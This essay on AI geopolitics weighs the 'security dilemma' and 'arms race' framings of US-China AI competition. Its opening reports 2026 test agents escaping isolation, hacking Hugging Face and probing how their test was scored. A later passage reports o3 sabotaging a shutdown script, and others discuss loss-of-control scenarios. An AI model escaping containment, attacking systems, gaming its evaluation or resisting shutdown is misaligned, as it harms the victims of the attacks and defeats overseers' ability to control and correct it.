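The larger incident of 2026 happened between 11 and 13 July, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Agents that were supposed to be isolated got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

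Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research then examined what the agents had done. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own report found that the agents behaved worst when they had plenty of time to work on a task that might be impossible.

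The outside review was only partly independent. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the review's terms and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. The review left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Other researchers had traced earlier activity by OpenAI agents to a German wiki, where the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that employees had discovered the activity and shut the agents down, but OpenAI did not announce the episode.

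In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for a global effort to strengthen defences against AI threats. OpenAI paused some of its training. Hugging Face is also an American company, so there was little reason to consider blaming a foreign state. For foreign governments, the attack was mainly evidence that one American company could accidentally produce something resembling a large, coordinated hacking operation.

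### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX has already made decisions that affected a war, without any AI agents. In February 2022 it switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, over Ukraine within hours of a minister's public request. The Ukrainian army soon depended on Starlink for communications and drones. That September, Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, for a sea drone attack on the Russian fleet, but Elon Musk refused.

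Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near Crimea. Isaacson corrected this soon after publication, saying that there had been no coverage there and that Musk had declined to enable it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also cited American sanctions and said that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn the service on. In July 2025 Reuters reported a more serious case, in which Musk had ordered staff to cut existing coverage in parts of Ukraine during an offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

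The refusal brought SpaceX no obvious commercial gain. Musk feared that an attack on Crimea might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons, and he acted on his own judgement of that risk. Heads of government normally make such judgements, and a general planning an operation would have good reason to fear a supplier who makes them. Washington's remedy was a fairly ordinary contract, confirmed by the Pentagon in June 2023, that made the US government the customer for Starlink services in Ukraine.

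Shaw's phrase about market forces fits Nvidia's campaign to sell chips to China, because the company wanted the revenue. It doesn't fit Musk's case or the two break-ins very well. Musk was making policy, and OpenAI lost control of its own system without anyone there choosing the result.

Competition may have made the accidents more likely by encouraging OpenAI to run ambitious tests before its containment was ready. But the public accounts mostly describe weak safeguards and tasks that gave agents a reason to misbehave, and a laboratory without competitors could have made the same mistakes.

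The difference affects which measures can help a frightened government. Fines and taxes can change what is profitable, but they do little to sway an owner with strong views on nuclear war. A customer can protect itself against such an owner with a firm contract or a second supplier. Neither would have kept OpenAI's agents out of the Medicare portal, since Services Australia was not using OpenAI's model at the time. Better containment at OpenAI or a more secure portal might have kept them out.

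### Are technology companies geopolitical powers?

Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies have become geopolitical actors. In his view, they exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space because they set its rules and governments cannot fully reach it. He and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, extended the argument in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), calling for AI companies to take part in international governance alongside states.

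Ukraine's experience with Starlink supports Bremmer's argument, since its army had to ask Elon Musk for permission to use the service for fighting in a particular place. But the political scientist Stephen Walt argued in reply to Bremmer's original essay that states would remain the dominant actors. A company's staff, buildings and bank accounts are all inside some state's territory.

In 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge ordered internet providers to block Elon Musk's social network X, which had defied court orders. The judge also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet provider, to cover X's fines. Starlink at first refused to block X but complied days later, after the telecommunications regulator warned that it could lose its licence. X paid its fines and returned in October.

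SpaceX refused a request from the Ukrainian army over Starlink, its satellite internet service, but later gave way to a Brazilian court. Brazil was a profitable market that could manage without Starlink, while Ukraine was at war and had no good substitute. A company's power over a state therefore seems to depend mostly on how badly the state needs what the company sells. Even countries with fairly small markets can use access to them as leverage. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people.

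The European Union has the broadest formal powers over foreign AI companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a company to reduce serious risks, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

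By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months. It can begin by requesting information without announcing it, and fines take much longer. For example, the Commission took two years to fine X €120 million under a separate law on online platforms. The number of fines in the first few months would therefore be a poor measure of how the Commission has used its powers.

The AI Act also largely exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. This leaves a gap, because both of the 2026 incidents involved internal models. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might argue that the Act applies if an agent escapes onto the internet, but lawyers could dispute that for years. Australia's proposed rules would address the gap more directly by requiring security controls at every stage of development.

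A government that punishes a foreign company may also end up in a dispute with the company's home state. Weeks after the Commission fined X in December 2025, the US State Department barred four campaigners and Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the United States. Breton had left office more than a year before the fine. European officials deciding whether to withdraw an American model must now consider how the US government will react, as well as the company.

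### Depending on someone else's companies

Even after the breach, Australia wanted investment from OpenAI as well as an apology. In December 2025, OpenAI had offered to support "sovereign AI infrastructure" there (OpenAI, 2025), and ministers had welcomed a related A$7 billion investment (Charlton, Chalmers and Ayres, *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*). Australia's cybersecurity agencies have also asked the government to let frontier companies train models in the country so that it can gain "access and influence" over leading systems. This suggests that the government does not fear OpenAI as it fears a hostile state.

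This gives the companies some bargaining power. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the parliamentary inquiry that Australia would need to change its copyright law to encourage local data centres and training. The Australian government has so far refused to exempt them and told them to negotiate licences with Australian rights holders. It may also want data centres from the same companies it hopes to regulate more firmly, so it has to decide how severe its new penalties can be before companies invest somewhere else.

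Local data centres are also meant to keep AI available if a diplomatic crisis cuts Australia off from computers abroad, according to HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters*. They would help if a connection broke or a foreign data centre closed, but they would have been little use against an order like the one in June that barred foreigners from Fable 5. An American company with servers in Sydney would still have had to obey it.

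Open-weight models give smaller states more protection from AI companies and those companies' home governments, but many of the best ones in late 2026 came from China.

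## Objections to calling it a security dilemma

Some critics think the term "security dilemma" does not fit AI because companies compete for different reasons than states do. A state in a security dilemma wants safety, whereas OpenAI's investors want profits, and OpenAI would be competing with Google even if China had no AI industry. Other critics think the whole idea of a race between states is mistaken, or that it mainly helps the companies that promote it.

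### Companies that would build AI anyway

In the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that the leading AI companies are in a close to zero-sum fight for market share, and that it is misleading to project that fight onto countries. The United States and China can both benefit from better medicine, even though Google and OpenAI compete for the same customers. On this view, the supposed spiral begins with an ordinary product launch. A company launching a chatbot does not meet Shiping Tang's conditions for a security dilemma, which require states to build up power as a defence against uncertainty.

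The usual reply is that the spiral comes from how governments react. An official alarmed by a rival's new capability has little reason to care why somebody built it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, describes such a sequence. The US restricted exports of advanced chips. China then restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in May 2024 announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. Each government acted at least partly for its own safety but left the other more exposed.

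In these examples, governments are reacting to other governments. Beijing was responding to export controls, so its response is weaker evidence on whether companies can start a spiral. The Reuters report that Chinese officials feared Anthropic's Mythos model is better evidence, though it relies on two unnamed sources.

Commerce and fear can also combine to increase AI production. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each country's companies would produce 100 units of militarily useful AI for purely commercial reasons, and that each government then adds half of the other country's total. Both countries end up with 200 units. If each government adds only a tenth, both end up with about 111. In either case, fully reassured governments would add nothing, but each country would still have the 100 units its companies produce for commercial reasons.

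The objection is therefore right that diplomacy cannot remove the commercial part of the race. "Security dilemma" may still be a useful name for the rest, but that depends on how strongly governments react, which nobody has measured.

### Whether it is an arms race

Paul Scharre of CNAS made the best-known attack on the phrase "AI arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses a definition proposed by the political scientist Michael Wallace in 1979, under which an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from the military rivalry itself and not from domestic forces, and the countries must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies.

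Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the last two conditions, but he thinks the comparison fails on spending. Wallace put normal growth in military budgets at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes as much as 25. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

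By 2026 the spending figures fit Scharre's argument less well. The Pentagon requested about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems that year. Growth from the $5 billion to that sum in six years would be almost 18 per cent a year before inflation. But the first figure covers AI research and the second covers mostly drones and other uncrewed vehicles, so much of the apparent growth may come from counting different things.

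Wallace's test also applies to whole military budgets. The American request for national defence in 2026 was about $1.01 trillion, roughly 13 per cent more than the year before, but nearly all the increase came from a one-off spending law. China's announced defence budget has been growing by about 7 per cent a year, although many outside analysts think it omits a good deal of spending. Autonomous systems made up little more than 1 per cent of the American request. Scharre's conclusion still seems right, at least on Wallace's definition.

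Stronger evidence that market forces drive the AI security dilemma makes the competition look less like an arms race under Wallace's definition. The four largest American investors planned capital spending of more than $720 billion in 2026, and their spending was growing much faster than either country's military budget. Wallace would exclude this spending because its causes are largely domestic. Scharre adds that counting private money would only weaken the case for calling this an *arms* race, since companies spend most of it on things other than weapons.

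Some scholars use the term more broadly. Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, in *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, include military doctrine, supply chains, technological sovereignty and the location of innovation hubs. This definition covers more of what governments worry about, but it also covers nearly any rivalry over technology.

None of this counts against the term "security dilemma", which Scharre considers a much more accurate description. He points out that states can make each other less safe without spending much. If one army lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Automated trading has already contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. No authority can halt a war the way a regulator can halt trading when prices move too fast.

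He also worries that fear of a rival will lead armed forces to skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic effect that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The case shows that rushed testing can be dangerous, but it is weak evidence that foreign competition causes the rush, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

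### States that may want dominance

If either Washington or Beijing wants to dominate the other, its rival is right to be afraid, and in Glaser's terms there is no security dilemma. Reassurance would then fail, because the ambitious state would keep building while its rival held back.

American strategy documents give Beijing some grounds for suspicion. In January 2025 Trump ordered officials to write a plan for "securing and advancing American AI dominance" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The plan, *Winning the Race*, appeared that July, and its opening statement calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

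Some American hawks still find these documents too soft. Dodge and Hochberg complain that the July plan mentions China only twice, and that the National Security Strategy of November 2025 treats China mostly as an economic challenge. They especially scorn a line they attribute to the 2026 National Defense Strategy, about a "decent peace" that China could also accept.

In 2017 China set a goal in its AI plan of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. In April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software, and warned of unprecedented risks. Three months later, China published an action plan for global AI governance and proposed a new international organisation for AI. Dodge and Hochberg read this as an attempt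 to set the rules in China's favour.

These statements are poor evidence of motive. A government that fears being dominated also wants to be ahead, and the American plan presents dominance as a requirement of security. A country that cannot buy the best chips has a defensive reason to make its own. Leaders also write such documents partly for domestic audiences, who like to hear that their country will win.

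A more revealing question is whether either government would settle for a tie if it could verify one. The call for unchallenged dominance suggests that Washington might refuse. Abiri reports that Beijing has warned against any framework that might "contain China's AI development". This could mean that Beijing rejects all limits, or only those that fall harder on China.

Even a moderate suspicion that a rival wants dominance can prevent restraint. In the earlier stag hunt, a state needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose a rival will hold back if it wants only safety and arm if it wants dominance. The state should then arm if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival wants dominance. Two governments that both want only safety could easily doubt each other that much after reading each other's documents.

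### China as an argument against regulation

Shaw describes market forces as driving the rivalry between states. Several critics argue that companies have instead used the rivalry to protect themselves from regulation. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race.

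Much of Abiri's evidence comes from what companies told the White House in March 2025, when it was preparing its AI plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government in exchange for relief from 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted officials to remove barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, but also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly.

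Politicians made the same connection. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* traces the tactic to the mid-2010s and says that people with industry interests used it against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a more recent example. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, attended Trump's 2025 inauguration and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War."

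*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays against the arms race framing, written by diplomats, economists and other experts at the University of Cambridge's invitation. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. She argues that nobody knows where the finish line is, so leaders who believe in the race will refuse to slow down or help anyone else. Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, points to aviation, where strict testing and shared safety standards have not stopped innovation. Computer Weekly summarises both arguments in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Both arguments about where the framing leads are sensible, but neither shows that it changed a particular law.

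The evidence that the China argument has influenced policy is mixed. Trump justified revoking Biden's AI order by saying its safeguards threatened American technological leadership. But he had promised before the election to revoke it, so the China argument may only have helped him defend a decision he had already made.

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. The Senate voted it down 99 to 1. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Trump tried to achieve the same thing by executive order that December, but by March 2026 he was accepting some regulation on the issues that worried the public most.

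China may have relaxed its rules for similar reasons. Its draft rules on generative AI would have required services to obtain a licence, but the final version of July 2023 dropped this general requirement. Reuters reported that Beijing wanted to support the technology. The final rules still required security assessments and obedience to "core socialist values". Abiri acknowledges that evidence about Beijing's motives is more circumstantial, because its internal debates are secret.

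The China argument can also lead to more regulation. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) points out that the argument ties AI to national security, which gives officials a reason to shut out foreign companies and to require reviews or licences for models built at home. Companies that describe their models as strategic assets can foresee that officials might treat them that way. Something like this happened to Anthropic in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Fable 5.

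The evidence shows that companies have used fear of China to argue against regulation for about a decade, and that politicians repeat the argument. The evidence is much weaker on how many decisions the argument changed. Some of the fear is probably sincere. Werner thinks the early writings of Sam Altman and Dario Amodei show that they really believed whoever leads in AI will take everything.

Fear can still start a spiral even if it is commercially useful to AI companies. Werner notes that Chinese leaders also hear American companies' warnings. If they believe that the country in second place will be permanently subject to the winner, they have reason either to speed up or to try to stop American development. The main practical lesson of this objection is that governments need estimates of foreign AI from people who don't sell AI.

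### Commercial AI on the battlefield

All these arguments assume that a lead in commercial AI matters in war. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, doubts that it does, or at least that it matters as much as officials expect. He argues that by making prediction easier, AI raises the value of good data and of human judgement about what to do with a prediction, neither of which it can supply for itself. Businesses have both because they operate within stable institutions. A ride-sharing company, for example, has records of millions of similar trips, and everyone agrees that the passenger should reach the address.

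Lindsay compares war with eight conditions, listed by Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell, that make a task suitable for machine learning. They include plentiful examples, clear goals with clear feedback, and a situation that doesn't change quickly. But wars are rare and each is different, the enemy tries to deceive, and politicians and commanders often disagree about what they want to achieve. Lindsay thinks war comes closest to meeting the condition that errors are tolerable, but even that doesn't hold in nuclear operations or hostage rescues. If AI makes war faster, the situation will also change faster, which makes the models less reliable.

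Lindsay finds a precedent in the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could write trustworthy software for it. Programmers usually make military software reliable by fixing it in the field, but this system would have had to work the first time, against unknown weapons and decoys, in a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

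None of this makes military AI useless. Lindsay expects it to work where an organisation has a stable, well-defined problem, as in logistics, administration and some kinds of intelligence work. Recent wars fit this fairly well:

- **Ukraine:** Both sides have used drones with software that keeps them on a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. This is a narrow task with an obvious measure of success.
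- **Iran:** The Pentagon reportedly used Anthropic's models, which its analysts already used for intelligence work.
- **Gaza:** Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants. Israel had years of surveillance data, and the worst disputes were about judgement, such as how many errors and civilian deaths commanders would accept.

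Part of Lindsay's argument is out of date. He treats long chains of reasoning as unsuitable for machine learning, but by 2026 general-purpose models had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In November 2025 Anthropic revealed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of the work in an espionage campaign, according to Dodge and Hochberg. The group attacked about thirty organisations and got into roughly four.

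The espionage campaign also supports Lindsay's expectation that AI will be more useful in conflicts within shared institutions, such as computer networks, than in open war. Spying and subversion of this kind tend to be slow and inconclusive. If he is right, the AI rivalry may look more like a permanent contest between intelligence agencies than like Europe in 1914.

States can still arm against a capability that turns out to be weaker than they expected. Before the First World War, Europe's generals prepared for a quick war that their own weapons had made impossible. Lindsay himself thinks that high expectations for military AI push the American and Chinese defence communities to invest in it, and that outsiders have trouble judging claims about it. An army may gradually learn that its own systems are unreliable, but is much less likely to learn this about its rival's.

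### The dispute over restraint

Katzke and Futerman think that two states racing towards superintelligence would be in a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They adopt the race advocates' premise that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and assume that states mainly want to survive. They argue that even the winner of a race would then be in great danger.

A rival might start a war to stop the leader from gaining a decisive advantage, unless it doesn't know about the project, is misled about its progress, or thinks it can still win the race. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the leader loses its lead if spies can steal the work, and the rival has more reason to attack if they can't.

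The leader might also lose control of the system. An AI that could defeat every army would be disastrous if it acted against its makers' wishes, and they would have little time to test it because a decisive lead would require very fast progress. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army. An American victory intended to protect the country's democracy might therefore end it.

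In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If the other state will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11 per cent, so even quite poor inspections could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

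This result depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If holding back alone means being at a rival's mercy, and so has a payoff of −20 instead of 0, the threshold rises to about 72 per cent.

In another, less encouraging example from the same paper, an American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. The government therefore builds, and would prefer restraint only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would hold back too. The example leaves out war and the danger to democracy. If these raised the total risk of racing to 40 per cent, just over 60 per cent confidence would be enough. The case for restraint therefore depends on how dangerous racing is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position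 on how likely a loss of control would be.

Dodge and Hochberg reject most of these premises. They think China wants to change the world order and would use a treaty to gain an advantage. American courts would make American companies obey the treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in models and hardware, so slowing everyone down would help it. This last point is weak evidence of bad intentions, because a frightened country that had fallen behind would want a treaty for the same reason.

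They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They want the United States to move as quickly as possible while denying its adversaries chips, cloud computing, software and talent. They cite estimates that the West's control over key supplies could last five to ten years, and believe strict enforcement could make it last ten. Chinese companies have rented chips abroad for three years, which suggests that such enforcement would be hard.

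| | Katzke and Futerman | Dodge and Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| **What China wants** | Survival above all, by assumption | A different world order |
| **What winning the race would bring** | Little, after the risks of war, lost control and tyranny | Military superiority worth having |
| **Whether inspectors could detect cheating** | Well enough, for a superintelligence project | Almost never |
| **What would restrain a rival** | A treaty that each side trusts | Lack of access to technology |

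They disagree less about ordinary AI, since Katzke and Futerman's proposal covers only projects to build superintelligence.

Dodge and Hochberg also present evidence that fits the opposing case better than their own. In a 2025 test by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven of 100. The situation was contrived, but Dodge and Hochberg take the result seriously as a sign that AI may act to protect itself. They do not consider whether moving as quickly as possible would make such behaviour harder to correct.

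Katzke and Futerman's own account of arms control history raises a more serious problem for their argument. Other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to stop it, so detecting violations is not enough to enforce an agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect states to comply mainly because they fear a catastrophic race. That is plausible if every state wants only safety, but much less so if one of them wants to dominate.

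If Katzke and Futerman are right that AI could give a state a decisive advantage, denying China technology has its own risks, because China might expect to fall permanently behind and attack while it still could. That danger is smaller if AI brings only gradual advantages, but then the United States also has less reason to develop AI as quickly as possible.
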